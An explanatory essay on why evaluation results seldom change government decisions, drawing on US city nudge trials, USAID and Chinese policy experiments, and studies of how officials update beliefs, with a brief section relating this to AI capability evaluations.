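# Why rigorous evaluation results often fail to change government decisions, and what this means for AI capability evaluations

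## What it means for an evaluation to change a decision

Since at least the early 1970s, people who evaluate government policies have worried about how seldom their results seem to matter. In one randomised trial, a US city department texted reminders to people who had to appear at a show-cause hearing. The department stopped sending the reminders after the trial, but it now sends similarly worded texts about citations. *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2024) records the case among 73 trials in 30 US cities. Whether that trial changed a decision depends on what counts as changing one, and researchers have disagreed about this for decades.

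### Trials, effect sizes and adoption

A randomised controlled trial (RCT) assigns people or places to a policy by chance. In one of the city trials, some people with overdue traffic fines got the city's usual letter and others got a simplified one. The researchers compared the share of each group that paid within three months. Since only chance decided who got which letter, the two groups should otherwise be similar, so the researchers can attribute a difference in payment to the letter.

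That difference is the effect size. Across all 73 city trials, the new letters and messages raised the outcome the city wanted by an average of 1.9 percentage points, from a base of about 15%. Roughly 17 people in 100 paid, registered or turned up, compared with 15 who would have done so anyway. The same effect is a 13% increase relative to the base, which sounds much more impressive, so it helps to check which figure a report is using.

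A new letter that makes no difference will sometimes do better than the old one by chance. Researchers therefore ask how often a gap at least as large as the one they measured would appear if the letter had no effect. If the answer is less than one time in twenty, they call the result statistically significant. In practice, this means the estimate is at least about twice its standard error, a measure of how much the estimate would vary from one sample of people to another. The average effect of 1.9 points is about three times its standard error of 0.6, so it is significant. In 45% of the individual trials, at least one of the tested versions also had a significant effect. Significance depends on the number of people in the trial as well as the size of the effect, so a trivial effect can be significant in a very large trial and a useful one can be missed in a small trial.

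Adoption means that a government makes the tested policy part of its regular practice after the trial ends. The trial records didn't cover what happened after the results, so starting in March 2021 DellaVigna and colleagues contacted every department, asked whether it still sent the letter or message, and compared the current text with the texts from the trial. They counted a trial as adopted if the department had used at least one of the new versions afterwards. If a version had several components, using half of them was enough, and a department that had used the new text for a while and then stopped (because of Covid, say) still counted. By this fairly lenient standard, the cities adopted 27% of the trials.

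Adoption is a useful measure because an outsider can observe it, but it doesn't capture the reason for the decision. Cities kept some versions whose measured effect was negative, and a manager might have switched to the simplified letter without a trial because they found it easier to read.

### Kinds of use

The usual terms for how officials use research go back to Carol Weiss, a Harvard scholar who spent much of her career studying the subject. *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization* (Weiss, 1979) lists seven ways of thinking about research use. Most later writers work with three, called instrumental, conceptual and symbolic use, and Weiss shares the credit for these. *The Historical Development of Evaluation Use* (Alkin and King, 2016) traces the split between instrumental and conceptual use to Robert Rich and the idea of symbolic use to Karin Knorr, both writing in 1977. Weiss developed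 the idea of conceptual use that same year, under the name "enlightenment".

Most people think of an evaluation changing a decision as instrumental use, in which the result directly settles the decision. For example, a city compares two letters asking people to pay a fine and from then on sends the one that brought in more payments.

Conceptual use occurs when a result changes how officials see a problem. It is slower and harder to trace to any one act. *Evaluation for Decisions*, Weiss's 1987 address to American evaluators, gives the example of a welfare programme with work requirements. If the data suggest that the requirements get people off welfare and also give them the independence they want, liberals and conservatives may both come to support requirements of some kind, even if no one copies the programme.

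In symbolic use, also called tactical or political use, officials cite a result to justify a decision they have already made. For example, a minister who has promised to close a programme might quote an unfavourable study at the press conference. Knorr also included cases where an official announces an evaluation to look active while putting off action. Patton's *Misuse* classifies studies commissioned purely for publicity or delay as misuse.

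Imposed use, a later addition to the list, occurs when officials act on evidence because a law or funding rule obliges them to, as when a school district must pick a research-backed programme to keep its grant. The obligation can be weaker in practice than on paper. From 1998 the US Department of Education's principles for drug-prevention grants called for research-backed programmes. A study commissioned by the department, and reported by Shah (2012) in *Drug and Crime Prevention*, found that schools ran a great many prevention programmes in 2004–05, but fewer than 10% of schools used ones with research support. Of those that did, fewer than half met minimum standards for delivering them as designed. Rules that do change what officials choose also have a drawback. According to the Evidence & Policy blog's *Why may evidence-based policies fail to improve policy performance* (2025), Weiss and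 her co-authors thought evidence-based policy worth pursuing but admitted that it discounts local professional judgement.

### What a count can miss

Counting only adoptions misses conceptual use. The department that dropped its hearing reminders counts as a non-adopter, even though it used the idea in another part of its work. DellaVigna and colleagues keep a separate category, "broad adoption", for such cases and for cities that went on to run their own trials. Weiss thought research influenced decisions mainly in this indirect way. She told the evaluators in 1987 that, according to research on the subject, a single study rarely redirects the programme it examined, but decision makers firmly believe that ideas from research influence them. Weiss also pointed out that officials who cite studies look rational to their colleagues and the public. This gives them a reason to report being influenced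 whether or not they were, which weakens their belief as evidence.

Counting citations has the opposite fault. *Quantifying the Relevance of Youth Research Cited in the US Policy Documents* (2025) describes an analysis by Zardo and Collie of policy documents on transport injury compensation in Victoria, Australia, in which every reference supported the policy and very little of the material was research. We would expect this pattern if officials collected references after deciding, but also if they had read the evidence, chosen accordingly and then listed their reasons, since few agencies publish the case against their own policy. Landry describes use as a ladder with six rungs (transmission, cognition, reference, effort, influence and application), and being cited is the third.

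*Determinants of using children's mental health research in policymaking* (Purtle, Nelson and colleagues, 2021) summarises the few surveys that exist, and two Australian ones disagree about how common tactical use is. When Zardo and Collie asked 372 health officials in Victoria how they had used academic research over the past year, 50% reported conceptual use, 45% instrumental use and only 19% tactical use. Williamson and colleagues interviewed officials in Sydney about how 131 policy documents had come about and scored their answers, and tactical use scored highest. The gap may have several causes, since the places and questions differed. But the Sydney figures are somewhat more believable, because people can give a flattering answer more easily about their general habits than about a specific document.

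The kinds of use also seem to have different causes, which is a practical reason to distinguish them. Purtle and colleagues surveyed 224 US state officials and measured four possible influences: leadership support for research, skill in handling it, barriers inside the agency, and poor communication of results. Only leadership support was linked to imposed use, and only skill was linked to tactical use, which more skilled officials reported more often. Officials who complained of summaries without a clear message and of little contact with researchers reported less instrumental and conceptual use. These are correlations among the third of officials who replied, so they suggest possible causes but do little to establish them.

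Counts of how often evaluations are used conflict partly because researchers disagree about what "use" means. At a meeting in Malibu and at a conference, both in 1987, Weiss and Michael Quinn Patton argued over how common use was. According to Alkin and King, Weiss asked whether an evaluation had been the only basis for a decision, or at least the overriding one, while Patton accepted much looser kinds of influence. Weiss was also thinking of studies for Congress and large agencies, while Patton was thinking mostly of studies for small local programmes where few people had a say. Other definitions are looser still. King and Pechman, whom *Intended Use of Findings* quotes, require only that someone with the power to act give the findings serious consideration. *Current Empirical Research on Evaluation Utilization* mentions a view on which taking in the results is enough. With definitions this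 varied, it is understandable that the evaluator Gary Henry told the Global Family Research Project that the term had "been stripped of meaning".

### Uptake

The later sections use a stricter definition, under which a result has uptake when the decision would have gone differently without it. The William T. Grant Foundation's *Studying the Use of Research Evidence in Policy and Practice* (2015) poses nearly the same question to researchers, asking whether the evidence changes what would otherwise have happened.

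The simple model in DellaVigna and colleagues' paper helps to make this exact. Before the trial an official expects the new policy to have some effect, m₀. The trial then measures an effect, s. Afterwards the official's expectation is a weighted average of the two:

m₁ = (1 − w) · m₀ + w · s, where w = σ₀² / (σ₀² + σₛ²)

σ₀² measures how unsure the official was before the trial and σₛ² measures how imprecise the trial is, so a precise trial changes an unsure official's view a lot. The official adopts the policy if m₁, together with anything else in the policy's favour, outweighs the cost and trouble of carrying it out. Uptake means that the official makes a different decision with m₁ than they would have made with m₀.

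Suppose an official expects a new letter to raise payments by 2 points, needs a rise of at least 1.5 points to justify the change, and gives the trial result and this earlier estimate equal weight. If the trial finds a rise of 3 points, the official's expectation goes up to 2.5 and the department sends the letter. The department has adopted the letter, but there was no uptake, because it would have sent the letter without the trial. If the trial finds no effect, the expectation falls to 1 point and the official drops the letter. This is uptake because the trial changed the decision, but in a table of adoption rates it will look like a trial that the city ignored.

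A result that confirms the existing plan therefore has no uptake, even if the study was good. It makes officials surer of the plan, which Donald Pelz, writing in 1978, would have called conceptual use, but it doesn't change their decision. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare make a related observation, that research showing what everybody already believed "was not news". A confirming study was still worth running if officials would have cancelled the plan had the result come out the other way, because the study was then a real check on the plan.

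The same question helps interpret null results. Suppose an agency tries a new job-training course, finds no effect and carries on without it. If the agency had not intended to expand the course anyway, the result did not change its decision, and should not have. A low rate of adoption therefore does not prove that officials ignore evidence, and some of the cities were surely right not to adopt what they tested. The worrying case is an agency that would have done the same thing whatever the trial found. D.A.R.E., a police-led drug education programme, may be such a case. It spread to 43 countries although, according to the Bureau of Justice Assistance, more than 30 evaluations found negligible long-term effects.

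A result cited to support a decision already taken did not change that decision, and the official would not have cited it had it come out differently. But symbolic use can still change someone else's decision. Pelz's example of symbolic use was evidence that helps an official justify a position to a legislative committee. If the committee would have voted the plan down without the study, then the study changed the committee's decision but not the official's. Uptake therefore has to be judged for one decision and one decision maker at a time. Judged that way, some symbolic use counts as uptake, and so does some imposed use. A district that replaces its programme with one from an approved list has changed course because of the evidence, even if nobody there has read it.

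This definition is hard to apply because nobody can observe what officials would have decided without the evaluation. Asking them afterwards is unreliable because, as the William T. Grant Foundation notes, officials mix research with news, experience and local politics in their thinking. Sometimes they may not even recognise that they made a decision. Weiss described policies that "accrete" through small steps in many offices, so that people see only in hindsight that a choice was made. The best test is to give a research result to a random selection of officials and compare what they do with what the others do. Hjort and colleagues did this with Brazilian mayors and research on a tax reminder letter, and the mayors who received the result were more likely to use the letter. Such experiments are rarely possible, so judgements about uptake usually have to rest on what officials had planned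 before the result arrived, and on how soon and in what way the plan changed.

### Capability evaluations of AI models

A capability evaluation tests what an AI system can and cannot do. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) breaks such a test into a task, the model under test, the conditions it works in (its tools and computing limits), and a method for scoring its output. A dangerous-capability evaluation tests for abilities that could cause serious harm. Testers might have a model try to break into a practice computer network, then record how often it succeeds and how far it gets. The score depends partly on elicitation, which is the effort, tools and prompting testers use to bring out the most a model can do.

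Model developers, independent evaluators and government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute all produce these evaluations. A developer can respond to a result by delaying a release or adding safeguards, which are measures that stop a released model from helping with harmful requests. A regulator can demand changes where the law allows it, and legislators can write new law. Businesses may also want to know the result before buying the system. Carro and colleagues note that several provisions of the European Union's AI Act already include standard tests of this kind, so the law will require some use of them from the start.

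A policy trial tests something a government could do, so "adoption" has a plain meaning. A capability evaluation tests for a possible hazard, usually in someone else's product, so the government has nothing to adopt. In Weiss's 1987 list of the uses of evaluation, it is closer to a warning than to guidance, because it can reveal a problem without showing which response would work. It can still change a decision, as when a model breaks into the practice network and its developer holds back a release that would otherwise have gone ahead. If the model fails at the task and goes on sale as planned, the result did not change the decision, and it then matters whether anyone was prepared to stop the sale if the model had succeeded.

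## How often governments adopt what they have tested

Trial records usually end with the results, so few researchers have counted how often governments keep the policies they test. The count for the 73 US city trials described above is the most informative, because DellaVigna and colleagues followed up failures as well as successes and got an answer for every trial.

### The city trials

The cities ran these trials with the Behavioural Insights Team (BIT), a UK-based organisation that uses behavioural science to improve public services. BIT opened a North American office in 2015, partly to support What Works Cities, an initiative that gives technical help to midsized US cities. Until 2019 the office and its partner cities tested "nudges", here meaning small changes to a letter, postcard, email or text message. The cities wanted people to pay overdue bills, register a business online, turn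 up for a police recruitment exam or take a free annual check-up. Some new versions simplified the text, some made it more personal, and some mentioned what other people do.

These trials seem to have faced unusually few obstacles to adoption. The changes were cheap, and the evidence came from the city's own residents. BIT tried to test only changes that the city could plausibly keep. Department staff helped design each version, and the city dealt with legal and political objections before the trial started. Afterwards BIT sent a short non-technical report and presented the results to the people concerned, including city leaders. Staff don't seem to have forgotten the results either. They brought them up years later in 15 cases and remembered them correctly in 14.

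With so few obstacles, the 27% adoption rate (20 of the 73 trials) looks low. The rate would have been 78% if the cities had adopted every new version that appeared to help, and 45% if they had adopted only those with a statistically significant improvement. The table compares the cities' behaviour with the average predictions of 118 people, mostly researchers, nudge-unit staff and government workers, from before the results were public.

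| Trials | Adopted | Predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Zero or negative effect | 25% (4 of 16) | 11% |
| Positive effect, not significant | 25% (6 of 24) | 23% |
| Positive and significant effect | 30% (10 of 33) | 47% |
| Bottom third of effect sizes | 17% | 13% |
| Top third of effect sizes | 38% | 49% |
| New communication | 12% (6 of 52) | 30% |
| Existing communication | 67% (14 of 21) | 41% |

### Did the strength of the evidence matter?

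In the first three rows, a city was almost as likely to keep a letter that had failed as one that had clearly worked. In *The illusion of evidence-based nudges*, Collins offers what he calls a cynical explanation, that running trials with a nudge unit is fashionable, while the hard work of putting the results into practice is less attractive.

But 73 trials are too few to show that evidence made no difference. Cities adopted what they had tested in 30% of the 33 trials with significant results and 25% of the other 40, a gap of 5 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval, the range of true gaps reasonably compatible with these counts, runs from about −15 to +26 points. A study of this size would have a four-in-five chance of detecting a difference only if the true adoption rates were about as far apart as 25% and 57%. Even if cities were 15 or 20 points more likely to adopt after a significant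 result, the study would probably have missed it.

The comparison by effect size is even less precise. The gap between the top and bottom thirds is 21 points, with an interval from about −4 to +45. The experts' prediction of 36 points is well inside that range, so the cities may have responded to large effects about as much as the experts expected. The study could not detect an effect of evidence, but these figures do not show that there was none.

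In 33 trials, at least one new version did significantly better than what the city would otherwise have done, but in 23 of those the city kept none of the new versions. DellaVigna and colleagues checked 28 reports that explicitly recommended for or against adoption and found that BIT's advice depended mainly on statistical significance, so BIT wasn't advising cities against the versions that had worked.

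### Existing letters and new ones

The main finding, shown in the last two rows of the table, is that cities adopted changes to existing communications far more often than new communications. In 21 trials, the city was already sending some version of the letter or message, and the trial changed its wording or design. Cities adopted 14 of these changes. In the other 52 trials, the city had sent nothing of the kind before working with BIT, and cities adopted only six of the new communications. The 55-percentage-point gap in adoption rates is large enough to be clear even in a small sample. Two of the new communications that cities dropped had raised the outcome by more than 20 percentage points.

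Whether the communication already existed predicted adoption much better than any other feature of the cities or the trials. If we pick one adopted and one unadopted trial at random and use only this fact to guess which was adopted, our guesses score 0.78 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Guesses based only on the strength of the evidence score 0.58, and those that combine the evidence with city features and the type of nudge score 0.72.

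The weak overall response to evidence also combines what looks like a strong response for existing letters with no visible response for new ones. Where a letter already existed, cities adopted nine of the ten trials with significant results and five of the eleven others. Subtracting these from the totals shows that, for new letters, they adopted one of the 23 trials with significant results and five of the 29 others. The numbers are tiny, and an exact test on the existing letters gives a p-value of about 0.06, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. Among existing letters, adoption was also less clearly related to effect size than to significance. Still, if the pattern is real, results did change decisions where the department already had a letter.

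The 67% adoption rate overstates how often the trials changed a decision. Cities kept new wording for existing letters nearly half the time even without a significant result, perhaps because staff found it clearer, so some of the nine adoptions after significant results would presumably have happened anyway.

DellaVigna and colleagues estimate how much improvement the cities missed by not adopting what worked in their trials. For each trial, they take the version with the largest measured effect and assume that the effect would last. If the cities had adopted that version whenever its effect was positive, the outcomes they cared about would have risen by an average of 2.70 percentage points. The versions they did adopt produced an estimated 0.89 points, about a third of that. The cities got 2.31 of a possible 3.24 points for existing letters but 0.32 of a possible 2.48 for new ones, which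 account for about 85% of the total missed improvement.

The 2.70 figure is probably too high. The calculation uses the version with the best result in each trial, and some of those results were due to luck. It also counts every positive estimate as a real effect, even when it wasn't statistically significant, and leaves out the cost of sending 52 new communications year after year. These problems are less likely to explain the difference between existing and new letters, because the same method produced both sets of figures.

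### Organisational inertia

The authors' preferred explanation is organisational inertia, the tendency of an agency to keep its existing routines and drop what has no routine to carry it. They describe adoption as two decisions. The department first decides whether to send anything at all, at an organisational cost C₁, and then decides what the message should say, at a cost C₂. In a simplified version of their model, it adopts when

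m₁ > C₁ + C₂

where m₁ is the improvement that officials expect after seeing the trial. For an existing letter C₁ is close to zero, since someone already prints and posts it, and only the small cost of changing the text remains. For a new one, C₁ can be large.

Suppose a department considers rewording a letter worth the effort for an improvement of 0.5 percentage points, and keeping a new mailing going requires another 4 points. If a trial raises the expected improvement from 0.3 to 3 points, the department will reword an existing letter but won't keep a new one going. It still wouldn't keep the new letter if a much more precise trial gave the same result.

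Consistent with this account, cities that did not adopt a new communication always sent nothing afterwards, rather than a different version. When a trial had compared several new versions and the city adopted one, it chose the most effective in five cases out of six. Once officials had decided to send something, they seem to have used the evidence to choose the wording.

The first obstacle can't be only the one-off work of setting up, because by the end of the trial the department had already written the new letter, worked out whom to send it to and sent it. The recurring work remained. Someone had to remember the letter, find time for it and have a manager who expected it to go out.

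Broad adoption, the looser category mentioned earlier, was recorded for 22% of trials. Allowing for other features of the trials, it was 26 percentage points more likely after a significant result (with a standard error of 11), and no more likely when the letter already existed. This makes sense if inertia applies to a particular mailing, because the city can use the same idea in another message that it sends anyway. But the record of these cases depends on what city staff chose to mention.

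### Other explanations

Cities weren't randomly assigned to have an existing letter, so some other difference between the trials might explain the gap. A new letter may lack the budget that an existing one has, but printing and postage are unlikely to explain the gap, because DellaVigna and colleagues found nearly the same gap for paper mailings as for emails and other digital messages, which cost almost nothing to send. This comparison doesn't rule out staff time, which emails also require.

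Departments that already send letters might adopt more often because they are better run. Differences between cities can't explain the gap, because it is just as large between trials in the same city, though only ten cities had trials both with and without an existing letter. The study also compared departments by how many forms they had on their websites and how often those forms changed. On these measures, BIT's partners looked much like their counterparts in similar cities nearby. Departments with an existing letter posted more forms than the others but didn't update them more often, so some difference in capacity remains possible.

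Nobody measured officials' beliefs, so they are harder to check. Officials may have been keener on the changes to existing letters from the start. The authors think the opposite is more likely, since a city would be unlikely to create a new mailing for a trial unless it had high hopes for it. They also controlled for the policy area, the age of the trial, the seniority of the staff involved and several other features. The policy area could have mattered a good deal, as 43% of the trials with existing letters concerned money owed to the city, compared with 17% of the others. With these controls, the estimated gap rose from 52 to 60 percentage points. If the unmeasured differences resemble the measured ones, they probably don't explain the gap.

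Strong prior beliefs could still explain the weak response to evidence overall. Fitting the model of belief described earlier to the adoption data gives the median trial a weight of only 0.13. At that weight, an official who expected an improvement of 0.4 points and saw a trial result of 3 points would move to about 0.7. But these strong beliefs are inferred from the adoption rates alone, and a version of the model in which officials completely ignore the trial fits the data slightly better.

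The officials may also have had good reasons for not adopting what they tested. *Scaling Charitable Incentives* (2025) argues that policymakers weigh several outcomes while researchers concentrate on one, so officials may reasonably pass over the option with the best evidence. A manager in one of the cities might accept that a reminder postcard works and still think that staff have better things to do. The adoption data can't distinguish this from inertia, because in both cases the department sends nothing. The case for inertia would be stronger if the researchers had found departments that wanted to continue but let the letter lapse.

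### What city staff and forecasters thought

Their survey of city officials partly addresses this. They contacted the cities behind 31 trials that had found a positive effect without leading to adoption, and got answers for 25. They also surveyed 45 officials elsewhere who had some experience of evidence-based communication. Both groups rated seven kinds of help in getting an effective nudge into regular use. Priority from decision-makers ranked highest, followed by logistical support, training, extra staff and funding, with stronger evidence and simple reminders at the bottom. One respondent said evaluation was an extra on top of people's regular jobs, so if a manager doesn't expect it, "it falls off their priority list".

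The ranking calls for some caution because officials may prefer to blame a lack of priority rather than admit that they doubted the result or forgot about it. It also doesn't explain why leaders hadn't made the letters a priority. Still, if doubts about the trials had been the main obstacle, stronger evidence would probably have ranked higher than near the bottom.

The forecasters predicted an average adoption rate of 32%, which was about right, but they were much worse at predicting which trials cities would adopt. They expected an existing letter to raise the adoption rate by only 11 percentage points, a fifth of the actual difference. Government workers predicted 22 points, still less than half the actual difference. When asked why cities don't adopt, a third of the forecasters mentioned something like inertia, but they didn't expect existing letters to matter any more than the other forecasters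 did. Kim, who co-wrote the study, told the Stanford Social Innovation Review that adoption requires thinking deliberately about routines and structures, which cities often don't do at the start.

### Adoption rates elsewhere

Two other collections of trials and pilots are large enough to give a rate. One comes from Development Innovation Ventures, a fund at the US Agency for International Development (USAID) that gives small grants for pilots and larger ones for testing and expansion. Michael Kremer, an economist who co-founded the fund, and his colleagues examined how many of 41 innovations it supported between 2010 and 2012 had reached more than a million people. DellaVigna and colleagues give the share as 24%. The Center for Global Development's *The Case for Evidence-Based Innovation and Implications for USAID (and Beyond)* counts nine innovations, or 22%.

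The similarity to the 27% in US cities is largely a coincidence. The list in Kremer (2023), in *Innovation, Experimentation, and Economics*, includes home solar systems, affordable glasses and road safety stickers for Kenyan minibuses. The fund backed ideas meant to spread through the market as well as through governments and donors, as Kremer (2019) explained in his Nobel lecture. Success depends on how many people an idea reaches, so a company selling glasses to a million customers counts even without government action, while a programme that a small country adopts for all its 800,000 schoolchildren would count as a failure.

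Many of the 41 innovations had also never been through a randomised trial. According to Kremer (2024), 63% of the innovations with an earlier trial reached a million people, compared with 12% of the rest. This is the most encouraging figure for the view that good evidence leads to wider use, but it must rest on very few cases, since only nine or ten innovations reached a million people at all (five out of eight would give 63%). Innovations with an earlier trial are also likely to be more mature and to have better-connected backers. Kremer disclosed that he was the fund's scientific director and had helped to develop some of the innovations, so he has an interest in the result.

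The adoption rate was higher in China. *Policy Experimentation in China* (Wang and Yang, 2021) covers 633 policy experiments that 98 central ministries and commissions started between 1980 and 2020. The government rolled out 54% of them nationally. These were regional trials of major policies, such as carbon trading and agricultural insurance, that a central ministry already thought worth trying, rather than randomised trials of small changes. The way officials chose the test sites also made success more likely. Failed experiments usually stop spreading without anyone formally cancelling them.

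The three rates therefore have different denominators and different standards of success. The US standard is lenient about what counts as using the new version, but it requires the same department to use it. There is no normal adoption rate for a government to judge itself against. The few figures available for private firms are mixed, so they don't provide a clear benchmark either, although the forecasters expected firms to act on evidence more often than cities. One US car rental company tried varying its prices with the age of the car at ten sites and did not adopt the change at any of them.

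The advantage of existing channels seems to hold more widely. In the USAID portfolio, innovations that used an existing distribution network were about three times as likely to scale as those that had to build one. In *Which Development Innovations Scale*, Kremer and Thomas report the same association in a slightly larger set of grants, where low unit costs and rigorous evaluation were also associated with scaling. Existing networks are also cheaper to use, so cost may explain part of their advantage. DellaVigna and colleagues' reanalysis of the experiment with Brazilian mayors also suggests that existing channels help, though they acknowledge that another model fits those data about as well.

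### From adoption to practice

A ministry can adopt a policy that is then not widely carried out. *Incentives, Information, and Reminders for Bureaucrats* (Agte, Morales and colleagues, 2026) studies such a case in the Dominican Republic, where the education ministry had tested four short videos telling pupils what they stood to gain from staying in school. The videos raised test scores slightly and cut dropout by 3 percentage points in the trial, so in 2018 the ministry ordered every public secondary school to show them. This would count as a clear success in any table of adoption rates. During the trial, 83% of the schools assigned the programme carried it out. In the national rollout, only 37% of schools that got the ministry's standard emails and phone call sent in the required photo of pupils watching.

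The researchers then randomly varied what 2,724 school principals received. Telling principals about the trial results made no difference to the share that sent a photo, and the estimate was precise enough to rule out a gain of more than about 3 percentage points. Offers of technical help and a one-in-ten chance of winning a tablet computer did not increase the share either. Two extra reminder calls raised it by 20 points. In a second experiment, with an anti-bullying campaign, reminders added 24 points, while telling principals that the ministry was monitoring them added less than 5.

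Schools that had shown the videos during the earlier trial were no more likely to show them in the rollout. Agte and colleagues contrast this with the effect of existing letters in the US cities, but the two results are reasonably consistent. A school that took part in a trial two years earlier resembles a city that sent a new letter once, because neither had made the activity part of its yearly routine.

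The reminder result is harder to reconcile with what the US officials said, since they rated reminders among the least useful kinds of help. The officials may have underestimated how much they forget, as busy people often do. But the principals were also carrying out an order from the ministry, whereas in the cities somebody still had to decide whether to send the letter. A reminder can help someone who is already responsible for a task, but probably nobody was responsible for most of the new letters once the US trials ended.

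## Whether officials believe and weigh the evidence

In the US city trials, the researchers had to infer from adoption rates how much weight officials gave the results. Other researchers have asked officials directly what they believed before and after seeing a study. Their experiments help show at which step evidence fails to affect a decision. An official may never learn a result, may learn it without changing their mind, or may change their mind and still do nothing.

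### Learning the result

Officials who don't know what studies have found may still want to know. In *How Research Affects Policy*, Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021) ran an experiment with 764 Brazilian municipal officials, about half of them mayors, at conferences in 2017 and 2018. Each official received 100 tickets in a lottery for a trip to the United States and could bid some of them to learn what a randomised trial of an early childhood programme had found. A random draw then set the price, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid it and saw the result, so officials had no reason to overstate or understate what the result was worth to them. The average bid was 45 tickets, worth roughly $36, and 99% of officials bid something.

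The officials were spending free lottery tickets, not the town's budget, and those interested in education may have been more likely to take part. Still, they don't seem indifferent. Hjort and colleagues suggest that the officials hadn't looked up such studies because they didn't know the sources, faced a language barrier or found academic writing hard to interpret.

### Changing one's mind

Before bidding, the officials predicted how much such a programme would improve children's cognitive skills in their own municipality. Those who saw a result then predicted again. On average, they gave the study a little over a third of the weight in their new prediction and their earlier guess the rest. They gave a second study about a quarter. Officials varied a great deal. 28% didn't change their prediction, 15% moved away from the result and 13% overshot it. Some of this variation probably comes from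 the survey form, which only accepted answers in steps of 0.1 standard deviations, so rounding could hide or exaggerate a small change.

People can also repeat a number they have just read without believing it. To guard against this, Nakajima (2021), in *Evidence-Based Decisions and Education Policymakers*, surveyed US state and local education officials again after six weeks. The officials had first predicted how expanding charter schools, which are publicly funded but independently run, would affect maths scores in an unnamed city. Some then saw researchers' estimates, and others saw fellow officials' predictions. The researchers' estimates changed more minds than the officials' predictions did, and six weeks later the average official still gave the research nearly 20% of the weight in their prediction. The changes were large and lasting only among officials who had also read a short,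 accessible explanation of how the researchers had reached their estimate.

Both figures are higher than the weight of 0.13 that fits the city trials. The comparison is rough, because the right weight depends on how much the official already knew. Anything that stopped a convinced manager from sending a letter would also lower the cities' figure, so some of the apparent disbelief there may be organisational inertia.

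It is harder to say whether officials change their minds by the right amount. One of the Brazilian experiment's studies had 1,420 participants in Colombia, and another had 130 in Jamaica. If sampling error were the only reason for doubt, officials should have given the Colombian study about 11 times as much weight, relative to their earlier guesses, as the Jamaican one. They gave it only 1.8 times as much. Part of this underreaction could be sensible, because officials may also doubt that a foreign result will hold in Brazil, and a larger sample in Colombia doesn't reduce that doubt.

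Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, avoided this complication by describing their hypothetical results as replications of the same programme. They surveyed 400 people through World Bank and Inter-American Development Bank workshops and offices. About a fifth were policymakers, and the rest were aid staff and researchers. Each person assigned probabilities to a programme's possible effects on school enrolment, saw results that were randomly better or worse than they had expected, and then assigned probabilities again. The odds of giving the new results more than half the weight were about twice as high when those results were better than expected. Respondents also seemed to pay too little attention to the width of confidence intervals, though only one of three tests showed this clearly.

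Vivalt and Coville simulated how these habits would affect someone who read six studies. The typical respondent would expect a gain of 4.5 percentage points where the evidence supported 4.1, and would give a 95% range about a third narrower than it should be. The false confidence seems more worrying than the inflated expectation. Policymakers also started out more optimistic and surer of their views than researchers, despite knowing less about the programmes. But the two groups did not differ significantly in how they handled new evidence.

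Hjort and colleagues found that officials in Brazil did not respond more strongly to good news than to bad. Vivalt and Coville tested this more cleanly, because they assigned good news at random, whereas in Brazil whether an official got good news depended partly on what that official had guessed. However, the Brazilian officials were reacting to real findings.

### What officials look for in a study

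An official who accepts a result still has to judge how much it matters. In *Understanding and Increasing Policymakers' Sensitivity to Program Impact*, Toma and Bell (2022) asked US federal employees who work with evidence to choose the highest cost at which they would fund hypothetical programmes. The study had 192 participants from 22 agencies, according to the Office of Evaluation Sciences' official summary, *Understanding and improving how policymakers respond to program impact* (the paper gives 191). Each programme description included the number of people reached, the effect on some outcome and how long the effect lasted.

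Toma and Bell combined these features into a single measure of impact, which varied by a factor of up to 1,000 between versions of a programme. They then estimated the elasticity of the valuations, meaning the percentage change in value for a 1% change in impact. An elasticity of 1 would mean that value rose in proportion to impact, and the estimate was 0.33. At that rate, officials would pay only about twice as much for ten times the impact, and about ten times as much for 1,000 times the impact. (The official summary equates a doubling of impact with a 33% higher valuation, but an elasticity of 0.33 implies about 26%.)

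At least part of the problem was that the judgement was difficult, although officials might also reasonably value a programme for reasons unrelated to its impact, such as its political appeal. An "impact calculator" raised the elasticity by 0.20 just by converting the total cost into an annual cost per person helped, which participants could have worked out themselves. Showing two versions of a programme side by side raised the elasticity by 0.26, mostly by helping officials see which version was stronger and much less by helping them see how much stronger it was. Both aids worked mainly by leading officials to value weak programmes less. Neither aid improved the judgements that officials later made without it.

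In *What policymakers want*, Spohn, Lasky-Fink and Linos (2026) showed 1,713 US local government employees pairs of hypothetical programmes, described by 15 features that varied at random, and asked which they would recommend. Officials were 28 percentage points more likely to recommend a programme with a large effect than one with no effect, and no other feature mattered even a third as much. This is compatible with the previous finding, because someone can strongly prefer a programme that works to one that doesn't and still have little sense of how much more a far bigger effect is worth. Describing a large effect as a percentage change rather than in percentage points also raised recommendations by more than 10 percentage points.

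The quality of the research made much less difference. A randomised experiment added 2.2 points compared with a focus group, a difference that was not statistically significant, and a sample of 5,000 added 3.2 points compared with a sample of 20. Officials also rated studies with large effects as more rigorous, even when the studies were otherwise identical. This is risky because small studies are more likely to show large effects by chance.

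Nakajima's education officials didn't favour experiments over observational studies either, even though federal guidelines rank experiments highest. They did prefer larger studies, studies at several sites, and studies in places like their own. They may have cared more about sample size than Spohn and colleagues' respondents did because Nakajima left the findings out of the descriptions, so the officials could judge the studies only by their design. The Brazilian officials, who also had to choose before seeing the result, bid about 9% more for large studies. Officials may care about sample size when deciding what to read, then largely forget it once they see an impressive result.

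### Acting on the belief

In their second experiment, Hjort and colleagues studied 1,818 mayors at a convention in 2016. They invited 881 of the mayors, chosen at random, to a 45-minute session on letters reminding people to pay their taxes. A presenter showed an example letter and explained what several trials had found. Interviewers phoned the municipalities 15 to 24 months later, without knowing which group each mayor belonged to. About 32% of municipalities in the control group used reminders, and attending the session raised this by 10 percentage points.

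Only 38% of the invited mayors attended, so the invitation raised use by about 4 points. The estimated effect of attending is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about zero to 21 points. But the effect was nearly the same in tax officials' reports as in mayors' reports, so it probably doesn't come from mayors trying to please the interviewer. The session also had a lasting effect on beliefs. Estimates of how well the letters work were about 20% closer to the figure from the session, and both mayors' and tax officials' estimates improved.

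This is the best evidence here that learning a result can change policy, but reminder letters were an easy case. They were cheap, simple and uncontroversial, and could bring in money that mayors wanted. The mayors had the authority to introduce them, and the session took place at a convention run by an organisation they trusted. An expensive preschool programme would be a much harder test, because a mayor who believed in it would still have to find the money and staff.

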